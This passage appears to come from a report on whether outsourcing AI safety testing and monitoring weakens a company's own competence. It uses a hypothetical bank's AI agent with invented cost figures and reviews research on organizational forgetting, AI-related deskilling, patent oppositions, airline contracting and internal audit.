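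Cohen and Levinthal think a firm can only partly buy this ability back by hiring people or paying consultants, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and problems, and people acquire it by working there. They cite research by Lee and Allen that found new technical staff took a long time to become integrated. A single expert may not be enough either. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers," employees who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues, and argue that those colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. If the bank's only AI specialist warns that a clean red-team report covers too few attacks, the warning will help only if someone in the mortgage department or on the risk committee can understand it.

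### Knowing more than one makes

Many manufacturers buy parts but keep engineers who understand them. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, examined this practice in aircraft engine control systems, which regulate fuel flow, among other things. They argue that firms whose products combine many technologies need more knowledge than their own production requires, because the technologies develop at different speeds and the parts affect each other in ways nobody predicted. When technologies develop unevenly, an advance in one part creates mismatches with the others. A firm that understands the parts can coordinate its suppliers and make the whole product work.

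The bank's agent has both problems. The developer may release a new model every few months while the vendor's dashboard stays the same for a year. A seemingly harmless change to the refund screen might also lead the agent to treat a customer's typed note as an approval. This failure could occur even if the model developer, the dashboard vendor and the red-team firm each did their part properly, because it would come from how the parts interact.

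A related paper, *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, argues that make-or-buy decisions about knowledge differ from those about products. The bank can buy its tests and still keep the knowledge of how to test, but it then has to pay for both. This is a serious third option besides in-house work and outsourcing, and engine makers have evidently found it worth the money. But engine makers are large companies with big research budgets, and selling engines is their whole business, while a bank with one chatbot has less to spend and less to lose. Brusoni and colleagues also explain why firms keep such knowledge but don't measure how much worse the firms would do without it.

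### How fast organizations forget

Factories offer better measurements. The classic learning curve describes how the labor needed for each unit falls as a factory makes more of them, by roughly the same percentage with every doubling of total output. In this form the factory never forgets, because a ship built four years ago counts as much as one built last month. Researchers who want to allow for forgetting replace total output with a stock of knowledge, K:

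K(t) = dK(t−1) + practice

Here d is the share of last period's knowledge that survives, and practice is what the organization did in the current period. If d is 0.7 a year and a full year's practice adds 0.3, an organization that keeps practicing stays at K = 1, since 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. If it stops, K falls to 0.70 after one year, 0.49 after two and 0.34 after three. If it practices half as much, K eventually settles at 0.5. To estimate d, researchers check whether a factory's recent output predicts its current productivity better than its older output does. If so, the factory has apparently lost some of its earlier knowledge.

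Argote, Beckman and Epple, in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. Their results implied that a yard lost about 15% to 25% of its knowledge a month. At the faster rate, 3% would remain after a year without building a ship. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) found even faster losses in pizza franchises, which kept 47% of their knowledge from one month to the next. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner and estimated that 61% of the company's experience survived each year.

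Later work made the shipyard figures look much too high. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built a new dataset from US National Archives records to account for the different kinds of ships each yard built, since a yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship will slow down even if nobody has forgotten anything. His estimates of forgetting were far smaller than the earlier ones, and he concluded that the true rate may well be zero. The physicist César Hidalgo attributes a higher figure to Thompson, 3% to 6% a month, in a 2025 book that kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. Both versions are well below the original estimate, but the difference between them becomes large over several years.

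| Estimate | What the organization made | Knowledge left after a year without practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darr, Argote and Epple | Pizzas | Almost none |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | 3% to 14% |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliners | 61% |
| Thompson, in Hidalgo's account | Liberty ships | 48% to 69% |
| Thompson, in his own abstract | Liberty ships | Possibly all of it |

The aircraft estimate has met a similar challenge. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a reanalysis by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had been economists at McDonnell Douglas. They first looked at strikes, when assembly workers stop practicing but managers stay and keep production going with replacements. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal for both McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011. They then added factors that earlier research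 had omitted, including parts shortages and airlines' demands that the factory pull parts from unfinished planes to repair grounded ones. These factors explained the MD-80's rising costs well and greatly reduced the role of forgetting in explaining the L-1011's. For the L-1011, they had to use a substitute measure of parts shortages because Lockheed's data were not available.

The strikes are relevant to outsourcing because the managers stayed. They suggest that an organization can go a few weeks without most of its hands-on practice and suffer little harm if it keeps the people who understand the work. They don't show what happens after three years, by which time many of those managers would have left.

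Shipyards and aircraft factories can also detect lost skill sooner than safety teams can. A yard that has forgotten something sees its labor hours rise with the next ship and can retrain people, whereas a bank that has become worse at judging red-team reports sees no change until a failure reaches a customer. Even in shipbuilding, productivity was an incomplete measure. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that part of the yards' rise in productivity came at the expense of the ships' quality. A safety team's output is also an incomplete measure, since the team can close more alerts each month while understanding fewer of them.

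I would therefore not carry any of these rates over to safety work.

### People who handed work to AI

Two recent studies come closer to the bank's situation because they measure the judgment of people who had given part of their work to someone or something else. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centers then did some examinations with AI and some without, and Budzyń and colleagues compared the ones without AI to examinations from the months before AI was introduced.

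The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). HMP Global Learning Network reported that the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, with the odds of finding an adenoma at 0.69 times their earlier level. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centers and among most of the doctors, and that they considered it "a genuine change in behavior."

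The study is observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter, such as workload, may explain the result. The 648 later examinations came on top of all those done with AI, which suggests that the centers had become busier. The change also seems too fast to be forgetting, since doctors who have done thousands of procedures probably don't forget within a few months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point adenomas out. That habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, though patients' adenomas would be missed in either case.

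Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete coding tasks, half with an AI assistant and half without, using a Python library that was new to them. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding and fixing errors. The AI group finished the coding tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

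Random assignment makes it likely that the assistant caused the lower scores. But the experiment was small, and it cannot show whether the gap would last because the quiz followed immediately. It also concerns people who never learned a skill, whereas the Polish doctors already had one. Many deployers are like the engineers because they buy a monitoring product before anyone on staff has monitored an AI system.

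Some engineers in the AI group learned nearly as much as those who worked alone. They tended to ask the assistant for explanations or question it about code it had just written, while the low scorers mostly let it do the work. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who were already better at learning may have been more likely to ask good questions. Still, the result suggests that how people use outside help may matter as much as whether they have it.

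In one respect, handing a safety check to a supplier should damage competence more than handing it to an AI model. The Polish doctors still held the instrument and examined every patient, whereas bank employees who outsource a red-team exercise do none of it. But those employees don't have a tool pointing things out on a screen all day, so they have less opportunity to form the habit that may explain the doctors' results. A monitoring dashboard is the closest match to the colonoscopy study. An employee who reads only the conversations it flags will probably get worse at spotting the bad ones it misses, whether the bank built the dashboard or bought it.

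Hiring a red-team firm and using a model also differ in who gains the skill. When the bank hires a firm, the firm's staff get the practice that the bank's employees give up, and the bank can later hire one of them or ask them to explain a finding. When a model does the checking, perhaps nobody gets the practice. A model from the same developer as the bank's agent may also share some of the agent's blind spots, which is less likely with human testers. Hiring a firm may not avoid these problems, because the firm can hand much of its own work to AI models. Its staff would then miss the practice too, like the engineers who let the assistant write the code.

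### The erosion argument

The case that outsourcing weakens a buyer has four premises:

1. People learn to judge safety work by practicing it.
2. Outsourcing removes the practice.
3. Without practice, judgment decays.
4. An organization with weak judgment misses novel failures.

None of the four is certain, but if all of them hold, outsourcing safety work makes a buyer more likely to miss failures that nobody asked the supplier to look for.

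Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports the first premise, as does the research on learning that Cohen and Levinthal collected. But much safety work is repetitive, and Cohen and Levinthal warn that learning by doing makes a firm better at what it already does and can narrow the range of what it knows. An employee who has run the same 400 questions thirty times knows those questions well but may have learned little else. Practice also needs feedback. A red-teamer learns within seconds whether an attack worked, but someone who reads conversations and overlooks a bad one may never find out. The premise is therefore convincing for open-ended work, such as inventing attacks or investigating odd conversations, but weak for routine testing.

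Whether outsourcing removes practice depends on what the buyer's people do with the freed time. They could check a sample of the supplier's results, or sit in on its red-team sessions and learn attacks they would never have invented. Engine makers keep their knowledge of the parts they buy, and the engineers who questioned the AI about its code seem to have learned from it. This is the best reply to the argument, because it means the damage can be avoided. But the bank would have to keep paying people to practice after outsourcing the work to save their salaries. For a bank that never had testers, the premise should be that outsourcing keeps it from building the skills.

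The third premise has the weakest support from measurements. Estimates of forgetting shrank when researchers obtained better data, and the shipyards may not have forgotten anything. People also keep some skills for decades. The premise still holds, at least for AI, because the systems change. An employee who remembers perfectly how to attack a chatbot from 2024 may have little idea how to attack an agent that can move money. Judgment can therefore lose its value even if nobody forgets anything, and people who still do the work have far more opportunity to keep up.

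The supplier's wider experience may make up for the bank's weak judgment, which counts against the last premise. Long experience in one place can also make people less open to outside ideas. Cohen and Levinthal mention a finding by Katz and Allen that project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer they had worked together. And some failures don't take an expert to notice, because an angry customer will report them. These points apply most to technical failures that recur across companies, and much less to failures like the agent's advice to widowed customers, which take knowledge of the bank to recognize.

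I find the second and third premises the most doubtful because a buyer can influence whether they hold.

### The bank's costs, year by year

The bank's make-or-buy calculation left out novel failures and assumed that its staff would stay as capable as they were at the start. This version adds novel failures and loss of skill, again with invented figures. A novel failure arises once in five years on average and costs $10 million if nobody catches it in time. The supplier catches 20% of these failures. The bank's own testers catch 60% times K, where K is 1 for a team in full practice and falls by 30% each year without practice, which is close to the slower rate in Hidalgo's account of Thompson.

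In-house testing costs $2.0 million a year. The team misses 40% of novel failures, which adds an expected $0.8 million (0.2 × 10 × 0.4), for a total of $2.8 million.

Suppose the bank outsources and its former testers move to other jobs there. They no longer practice testing, but they still see complaints and the supplier's reports, so they can catch failures the supplier misses. If the former testers and the supplier catch failures independently, the chance that both miss a failure is (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.6K). The supplier charges $1.2 million a year for three years and then $1.7 million a year, the most it can charge before the bank gains by switching.

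| Year | K | Chance of missing a novel failure | Yearly cost if outsourced | The same, with half as many failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 46% | $2.1 million | $1.7 million |
| 2 | 0.49 | 56% | $2.3 million | $1.8 million |
| 3 | 0.34 | 64% | $2.5 million | $1.8 million |
| 4 | 0.24 | 68% | $3.1 million | $2.4 million |
| 5 | 0.17 | 72% | $3.1 million | $2.4 million |
| 6 | 0.12 | 74% | $3.2 million | $2.4 million |
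| In-house, every year | 1.00 | 40% | $2.8 million | $2.4 million |

Outsourcing is cheaper than in-house work for three years and more expensive from the fourth, when the price rises. Neither the price rise nor the loss of competence would make it more expensive by itself. If the former testers forgot nothing, the bank would pay about $2.3 million a year after renewal. If the price stayed at $1.2 million, the yearly cost would rise gradually toward $2.8 million but never exceed the cost of in-house work. Because of the early savings, outsourcing is still about $0.5 million cheaper in total over the first six years, and it becomes more expensive overall only in year eight.

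With half as many novel failures, the yearly costs after renewal are almost the same, and the savings from the first three years of outsourcing remain. So a bank whose agent only answers questions about opening hours should probably outsource the testing, while one whose agent moves money has more reason to hesitate. But nobody knows the rate of novel failures in advance. At 0.2 a year, if failures arise independently, there is a 55% chance that none arises in the first three years, in which case a manager who reviews the contract at renewal is likely to see savings and no sign of harm.

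The speed of forgetting changes the result only when forgetting is slow. Outsourcing falls behind in year four at any yearly survival rate below about 85%, which includes Benkard's 61%. If Thompson's estimate of zero forgetting also holds for safety work, outsourcing never falls behind. The result also depends on the supplier's skill. If the supplier caught 40% of novel failures instead of 20%, outsourcing would stay ahead until year six.

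Suppose the bank brings the work back in-house in year four. Its testers need time to recover their skills, so K rises only to 0.54 in the first year and 0.68 in the second. The bank would pay about $3.4 million in year four, compared with $3.1 million if it stayed with the supplier, and would not recoup the difference until the end of year seven. Recruitment would add to the cost. This is a mild form of Cohen and Levinthal's lockout, in which bringing the work back is worthwhile but looks like a mistake for two years.

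The bank could also keep a small team for $0.6 million a year and buy the rest. The supplier would run the routine tests, and two or three employees would read conversations, investigate oddities and try new attacks. Suppose this keeps K at 1, and the bank owns its tests and logs, which holds the renewal price to $1.4 million. The yearly cost is then about $2.4 million before renewal and $2.6 million afterwards, which is cheaper than in-house work in every year and cheaper than full outsourcing from the third year on. Part of the saving comes from owning the tests, which a bank with no testers could also do. Full outsourcing would then fall behind in-house work in year five instead of year four.

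It is optimistic to assume that the small team can keep K at 1 for less than a third of the cost of a full team. After renewal, the small team beats in-house work only if it keeps K above about 0.83. To do that, it needs roughly five sixths of the useful practice the full team used to get, which is possible only if most of the full team's hours went into routine tests that taught it little. If the small team, which costs the bank $0.6 million a year, only manages the contract and forwards the supplier's reports, K will fall almost as fast as it would with no team.

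## Statistical studies of companies that outsourced

The bank's costs over the years depended on an assumption about how fast its former testers lose their skill. Management researchers have looked for similar losses of skill in real companies by comparing those that outsourced a task with those that did it themselves. Their data come from patent departments, banks, carmakers and airlines, so the results apply only indirectly to AI safety work.

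### Why a simple comparison misleads

Lederman and Forbes write in *What Changes with Ownership?* that most evidence on in-house versus outsourced work comes from comparing different companies. Such comparisons work badly if the companies already differed when they made the choice, a problem researchers call selection. For example, a company may outsource a task because it is already bad at it.

In a hypothetical test, employees at 100 banks look for errors planted in a supplier's report. Half the banks have strong staff, who catch 60% of the errors, and half have weak staff, who catch 30%. Outsourcing doesn't affect anyone's skill, but the banks with weak staff are more likely to outsource.

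| | Strong banks | Weak banks | Errors caught, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsourced their testing | 10 | 40 | 36% |
| Tested in-house | 40 | 10 | 54% |

A researcher who compared the two groups would find a gap of 18 percentage points and might blame outsourcing for all of it.

Selection can also hide real damage. In *Adaptation and Vertical Integration in the Airline Industry*, Forbes and Lederman (2009) studied large US airlines that use smaller regional airlines, some owned and others hired under contract, to fly some of their routes. They found that the large airlines were more likely to use a regional they owned on routes with bad weather. Someone who compared only average delays might therefore conclude that ownership doesn't help, because the owned regionals fly more of the hardest routes. Similarly, if banks whose agents move money keep their testers, and banks whose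 agents only give out opening hours don't, the banks with testers may well have more incidents.

Researchers can adjust for size, age and other differences between companies only if those differences have been measured. Comparing each company with itself, before and after it outsources, removes the effect of every difference that stays constant. In the example, each bank would score the same before and after, so the false gap would disappear. The method fails if a company outsources because it is changing, as when a bank hires a red-team firm after its best testers have left.

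Lederman and Forbes chose the airline industry, where they could compare the same company under different ownership. Several major airlines bought some of their regional partners in the late 1990s, and several later sold theirs, so the same regional airline operated both as a subsidiary and as an independent partner. The comparison could still be biased, because a major airline chooses when to buy and might buy a partner just when it is about to invest in better operations at that partner's airports.

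The most convincing comparison would use an event that forced some companies to start or stop outsourcing for reasons unrelated to their skill. For example, if a testing supplier went bankrupt, a researcher could follow the clients that had to bring the work back in-house.

### Patent lawyers and unnoticed rivals

Some of the best statistical evidence for the erosion argument comes from patents. *The Hidden Costs of Outsourcing* (Reitzig and Wagner, 2010) studied 504 European firms that had each applied for at least 100 patents at the European Patent Office between 1980 and 2001. A firm can have its own attorneys draft an application or pay an outside law firm to do it. In an average year, the average firm outsourced 48% of its applications.

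An invention has to be new to be patented, so whoever drafts the application must search for earlier inventions. An in-house attorney who does this search also learns what competitors are working on. The firm can use that knowledge later to try to have a competitor's patent struck down. The European Patent Office has a fairly cheap procedure for this, called opposition, but a firm must start it within nine months of the grant, so it has to notice the patent early and know the field well enough to find a weak point. Reitzig and Wagner counted the oppositions each firm filed in a year, adjusting for how many patents the firm itself had applied for.

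Moving from drafting every application in-house to outsourcing all of them was associated with a 27% drop in oppositions filed. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 35%. The average firm filed 1.75 oppositions a year, so the drop amounts to roughly one fewer opposition every two years.

The outside lawyers did the job they were hired for well. Reitzig and Wagner report from a separate analysis that the more a firm outsourced, the more of its patent applications succeeded, so a manager who judged the contract by granted patents would have been pleased with it. But the firm lost a by-product of the work, one that no contract mentioned. Reitzig and Wagner doubt that firms could buy this by-product as well, because outside lawyers don't know a client's technology strategy and so can't tell which competitors matter to it.

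A red-team contract could have the same effect. An employee who spends a month attacking the bank's agent learns more than the weaknesses listed in the final report. They might notice, for instance, that the agent becomes oddly eager to please when a customer mentions a death in the family. That wouldn't count as a successful attack, but the employee would remember it if customers later complained about closed joint accounts.

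Outsourcing the oppositions too does not appear to explain why firms filed fewer of them. Reitzig and Wagner accounted for this possibility, and firms that used outside lawyers for oppositions filed more.

Selection could also explain the drop, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. Reitzig and Wagner compared each firm with itself in other years, which left 373 firms, mainly because this method can't use firms that never filed an opposition. But a firm might have decided in the mid-1990s that patents mattered less to it, and for that reason both closed its patent department and stopped attacking competitors' patents. In that case, outsourcing would not have caused the drop. Reitzig and Wagner concede that they can't rule out complicated selection effects of this sort.

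They also report that German firms filed more oppositions, which is odd because a strict comparison of each firm with itself could not detect that effect unless firms changed nationality. Mergers or inconsistent records may explain the result, but the study may instead have partly compared different firms with each other. The number of oppositions is also an imperfect measure of how many threats a firm notices, because a firm that files fewer may have seen the same threats and ignored the minor ones.

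Even if outsourcing caused the whole drop, the firms may have been right to outsource. Suppose the bank's former testers lost 27% of their ability to catch novel failures and then lost no more. K would stay at 0.73 in the bank's yearly costs, and outsourcing would cost about $2.6 million a year after renewal, compared with $2.8 million for in-house testing. The loss would have to reach almost half before outsourcing became more expensive. Nobody knows whether skill at testing AI agents would fall by the same amount, but the example shows that losing competence can cost less than preventing the loss.

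### Internet banking and car parts

Weigelt (2009), in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, studied US banks that were adding internet banking. Weigelt distinguished having a new technology from being able to fit it into the rest of the business and attract customers with it. A supplier can deliver a working banking website, but the bank's staff still have to connect it to how the bank handles loans, complaints and lost cards.

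Banks that relied more on outsourcing were worse at integrating the system and did worse in the market. A likely reason is that people learn much of what integration requires by building the system, and a supplier can't easily write that knowledge down for them. *Balancing Internal and External Knowledge Acquisition* (Grimpe and Kaiser, 2010) cites Weigelt's results and reports that prior experience may make up for part of the loss.

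This study is unusually close to the case of the bank's AI agent because it looks at banks buying websites. But selection could also explain its results. A bank with three programmers had a much better reason to buy its website than a bank with three hundred, and it would probably have had more trouble with integration whether it bought the site or built it.

The effect of outsourcing may also change with time. Novak and Stern (2008), in *How Does Outsourcing Affect Performance Dynamics?*, tracked the performance of car systems over the life of a model. Outsourced systems tended to perform better at first, while those the carmaker made itself improved more in later years. This makes sense if suppliers bring the newest technology and in-house engineers are better placed to respond to customer feedback after launch.

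Some of the later improvement could simply be due to a bad start, which leaves a system more room to improve and puts its engineers under more pressure to fix it. Carmakers may also keep in-house the systems they expect to develop further.

If the pattern holds for safety work, a short trial will favor the supplier, and the bank will need to repeat the comparison two or three years later to see whether its employees have caught up. But AI agents change much faster than cars. If every model update makes last year's tests partly useless, the bank may never get past the early stage when suppliers do better.

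### Airlines in bad weather

Novel failures are hard to study because those that go unnoticed cannot be counted. Bad weather at airports is the closest thing to them that researchers have measured.

Major airlines plan their schedules months ahead. When a storm makes it unsafe to land the usual number of planes, the Federal Aviation Administration orders a ground delay program, which reduces the number of landings. The major then wants to delay or cancel some flights so that more valuable ones can use their landing slots. It can take a slot from a flight operated by a regional airline it owns, but it needs the consent of an independent regional, often under severe time pressure. The independent regional has little reason to agree, because it pays for rearranging its crews while the major gets the benefit. Contracts don't settle these exchanges in advance because nobody can predict which flights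 a storm will affect.

Williamson described the problem that a client has to negotiate for what an employer can order. Forbes and Lederman (2010), in *Does vertical integration affect firm performance?*, measured its effects by comparing delays and cancellations on flights that major airlines operated themselves from the same airport on the same day, so that all of them faced the same weather. Majors that owned their regional partners at an airport did better than those that relied on independent ones, and their advantage grew in bad weather.

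Comparing airlines at the same airport on the same day removes differences in weather and crowding, but not in how much priority each airline gives that airport. For example, an airline that owns its regional partner in Chicago may also keep its best managers and spare planes there.

Storms are also more frequent and easier to recognize than novel failures. At the more congested airports, ground delay programs occur on almost three quarters of winter days, and everyone knows when one is in force. An airline in a storm has to act quickly on a problem it can already see. The bank would be in a similar position if an employee discovered the agent's advice to widowed customers one afternoon and needed the vendor to block it before the evening. The airline results suggest that the bank's own employees would make such a change sooner than a vendor would, but they don't show whether anyone would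 have discovered the advice.

A newer study, *What Does Governance Do?* (Forbes, Gil and Zanarone, 2025), complicates the case for ownership. It analyzed 627,822 flights from early 2017, comparing flights that the same major airline sold on the same route, some operated by its own employees and others by an independent regional airline. On ordinary days, outsourced flights arrived 6.6 minutes later, relative to schedule, than the major's own. During ground delay programs, the gap grew by another three minutes. The average delay was five minutes across all flights and 41 minutes during the programs.

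The major had the same control over landing slots on a route for both groups of flights, so Forbes and colleagues attribute the gap to how well each company manages its own staff. People in the industry told them, for example, that regional planes are sometimes slow to leave a gate the major needs.

Forbes and colleagues then separated the independent partners by how much future business each seemed to have at stake with the major. On ordinary days, partners with a lot at stake were seven minutes more punctual than the others, about the same advantage as the major's own flights had. The loss of punctuality from outsourcing therefore came almost entirely from the partners with less at stake. Most studies group all suppliers together, which would make this loss look like an effect of outsourcing in general.

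In their model, each side of a valuable relationship keeps its informal promises to protect future income. The supplier makes the ideal effort only if both sides value next period's income at 80% or more of this period's. If they value it at less than 75%, the informal arrangement collapses and the supplier makes half the ideal effort. Suppose a bank pays its red-team firm yearly and has a one-in-three chance of dropping it each year. The firm can then value next year's fee at no more than two thirds of this year's, which is below the 75% needed to sustain the arrangement. A bank that wants careful work without employing its own testers should therefore be cautious about putting the contract out to bid every year, even though frequent bidding protects it from lock-in.

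The estimates have two weak points. Majors fly larger planes than regionals do, and no aircraft model appears in both groups, so Forbes and colleagues can't compare a major's own flights with outsourced ones on the same model. They also had to infer the value of a relationship from how much bad weather a partner's routes had, assuming that a major gives stormy routes to partners it can hold to a promise. But a major might also give those routes to the partners that are best at flying, which would be punctual whatever their future business was worth.

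The bank lacks the clear performance records and first-hand experience that help an airline manage its partners. Every late arrival is recorded, so a major soon finds out when a partner has become careless. The model also assumes that both sides can see how good the work was, which a bank often can't. Majors operate many flights themselves, so they know what a punctual departure takes. Their good results with trusted partners may depend on that knowledge, and the study includes no airline that sold tickets without operating any flights.

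### Doing some of the work and buying the rest

Researchers have tried to find out how much outsourcing is too much for a company. Grimpe and Kaiser used surveys from 2001, 2005 and 2009 covering 3,966 German firms that had introduced new products. They measured success by the share of a firm's sales that came from products new to the market. As firms spent more on outsourced research relative to their sales, this share rose more and more slowly and then, according to the fitted curve, fell. Grimpe and Kaiser call spending beyond the peak "over-outsourcing."

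Hardly any firm in the data came near that peak.

| Firm | Spending on outsourced research, as a share of sales |
| --- | --- |
| Average firm that outsourced research | 2% |
| 90th percentile | 4% |
| 99th percentile | 38% |
| Estimated peak for a firm with no research of its own | 87% |

Grimpe and Kaiser acknowledge that firms rarely reach the peak of the curve. The decline after the peak is mostly extrapolated from the rise before it, so the data are decent evidence of diminishing returns but very weak evidence that outsourcing too much made any real firm less innovative. The study therefore doesn't establish that any particular share of safety work is safe or dangerous to outsource.

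The survey also provides a test of absorptive capacity. Outsourced research was more productive in firms that did more research themselves, but the effect was small for most of them. The average outsourcing firm spent 8.3% of its sales on in-house research. Grimpe and Kaiser estimate that this made its first euro of outsourced research only about 1% more productive than it would have been in a firm with no in-house research. For the most research-intensive 1% of firms, the gain was about 10%.

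These numbers suggest that a small in-house team does not make a supplier's work much more valuable. They may be too low, since spending is a crude measure of knowledge and a product's market success depends on much besides research. Grimpe and Kaiser also had only 4,564 observations of 3,966 firms, so most firms appeared once and they could not compare those firms' results over time. The firms that outsourced were about twice as large as the others and earned a larger share of their sales from new products (10.6% against 7.5%). Stronger firms may have been more likely to outsource, which would make outsourcing look better than it was.

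How a company divides the work may matter as well as how much it outsources. A firm that outsources half its patent applications can give up whole areas of technology, or it can keep drafting some applications in each. Reitzig and Wagner argued that if the harm comes from forgetting, doing some of the work in every area should reduce it. They sorted patents into 30 areas and found that firms whose in-house and outsourced patents were spread across the areas in the same proportions filed about 7% more oppositions than firms with no overlap.

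That recovers only a small part of the 27% loss, and the result is less reliable than their main one. It weakened when they looked only at older patents, and other measures of forgetting gave results they describe as counterintuitive. They also saw no sign that the loss sped up beyond some level of outsourcing, so there is no obvious point at which a company should stop outsourcing.

For the bank, the finding would favor keeping an employee involved in testing every product the agent handles. If the supplier did all the mortgage testing and employees tested only the card questions, the bank would soon have nobody who could judge a report on mortgages. The bank could still follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate work that is easy to measure from work that isn't, as long as employees did the hard-to-measure work for both products.

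Parmigiani's *Why Do Firms Both Make and Buy?* (2007) is about companies that make and buy the same product. Reitzig and Wagner draw from it the possibility that doing both is a distinct strategy rather than a midpoint between making and buying. If firms keep some work in-house for what it teaches them, an in-house team that shares testing with a contractor is worth more than its share of the tests suggests, and a researcher who records only the percentage of work outsourced will miss that extra value.

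### When companies choose well

Leiblein, Reuer and Dalsace (2002) found in *Do Make or Buy Decisions Matter?* that neither in-house production nor outsourcing generally led to better technology at semiconductor companies. Companies did better when their choice fitted the circumstances, such as how exposed a contract would leave them to a supplier's demands. This finding agrees with Williamson's theory and counts against any general rule that outsourcing weakens a company.

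It also shows why the average effect of outsourcing is hard to interpret. Suppose one bank's agent only gives out opening hours and another's moves money. The first bank outsources its testing, the second keeps an in-house team, and both have few failures. Because each bank chose the arrangement that suited it, a comparison would find no difference between outsourcing and in-house work, even though the second bank might have done much worse if it had outsourced.

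Chip companies have made these choices for decades and can soon tell whether a chip works. Most banks are choosing how to test an AI agent for the first time, and if they choose badly, they may not find out until something fails years later. So there is less reason to believe that the companies now outsourcing AI safety work are the ones that can do so without harm.

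## Studies of outsourced checking: internal audit, information security and clinical trials

A company that pays someone to look for faults has no quick measure of how well they looked, because a careless search that finds nothing produces much the same report as a thorough one. A major airline, by contrast, knows by evening how late its partner's flights were.

Suppose half of all customer-service agents have a serious fault. A thorough tester finds it 90% of the time and a careless tester 30% of the time. If the tester reports nothing, the chance that the agent has a fault is 9% with the thorough tester and 41% with the careless one. The bank can respond sensibly to a report of no faults only if it knows which kind of tester it hired.

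Asking the tester for reasons helps if the buyer can judge them. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a paper on grading security analysts' reports, gives an example of an analyst who dismissed an alert as a false alarm. The analyst reported that the affected product was not in use and that the traffic was for business, but didn't explain why ordinary business traffic would contain the specially crafted characters that had set off the alert. A manager who knew nothing about networks would probably have accepted the report.

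Outsiders have a clear advantage as checkers because they can report a serious fault the day before launch without making trouble for their own colleagues or boss. The security consultant Mertens lists freedom from conflicts between departments among the benefits of outside monitoring, and a lack of knowledge of the business among its drawbacks.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors check a company's controls for its board, while external auditors, who work for an accounting firm, review its published accounts. American companies could hire the same accounting firm for both jobs until 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned this after the collapse of Enron.

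Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2012), in *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, tested whether it made sense to ban external auditors from doing internal audit work for the same client. A firm that does both jobs has more income to lose if it challenges the client's accounts, but it also knows the client better. Before the ban, companies that gave internal audit work to their external auditor had a lower risk of misleading accounts than companies that kept it all in-house or hired a different outside firm.

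The comparison with other outside firms is the most informative part. If outsourcing alone had improved the accounts, hiring a different competent firm should have worked about as well. The improvement seems to have come from one firm using what it learned from the first job in the second. That gave the supplier a better understanding of the client, but the client's own staff may have become better or worse at judging the work in the meantime.

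According to CFO magazine, an early version of the study used data on 166 public companies from 2000 to 2002. It measured risk with an analytics firm's scores, which reflect factors such as the likelihood of lawsuits and corrected accounts, so the outcome is predicted trouble rather than discovered fraud. Companies also chose their own audit arrangement, and those with clean books may have been more comfortable letting their external auditor see everything. Richard Chambers, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, objected that internal auditors also examine operational, compliance and strategic risks, which the study did not cover.

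*Internal audit, alternative internal audit structures and the level of misappropriation* (Coram, Ferguson and Moroney, 2008) combined a survey of fraud at 491 organizations in Australia and New Zealand with a separate survey about internal audit. Organizations that outsourced all of their internal auditing were less likely to detect and report theft of their assets than those that did at least some of it themselves.

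But part of the gap in reported theft may reflect the size of the organizations, because reports depend on how much theft occurs as well as how much is noticed. Large organizations probably suffer more theft, and they can more easily afford their own auditors. Research by Barr-Pulliam, described by the Wisconsin School of Business, suggests that smaller companies rely more on outside auditors because they lack expertise, while some large companies outsource only specialties such as reviewing pension liabilities.

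The two results are compatible. Senior managers are often responsible for misleading accounts, which an accounting firm is well placed to recognize. An auditor who knows how the company normally runs may find it easier to catch someone who pads expense claims or steals stock. People who use company accounts seem to see the same trade-off. *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention* (2003) found that they expected outsourced teams to know less about the company, which may have offset any credit they gave those teams for greater expertise.

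The result on external auditors suggests that strict independence has a drawback for AI evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would bar the firm that monitors the bank's agent all year from also serving as the agent's independent evaluator, although that firm might know best where to look. The bank could recover some of this knowledge by having the monitoring firm brief the evaluator. Chambers similarly recommended that auditors learn from each other through regular, informal conversation.

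### An internal audit department at an AI developer

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks of AI developers went beyond particular models and safeguards to the companies' wider controls. They proposed using internal audit to fill the gap and rated the risks of three ways to staff it.

| Risk | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
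| Too little independence | Medium | Low | Low |
| Too little expertise | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Leaks of sensitive information | Low | Medium | High |
| Cost and inflexibility | Medium | Low | Medium |

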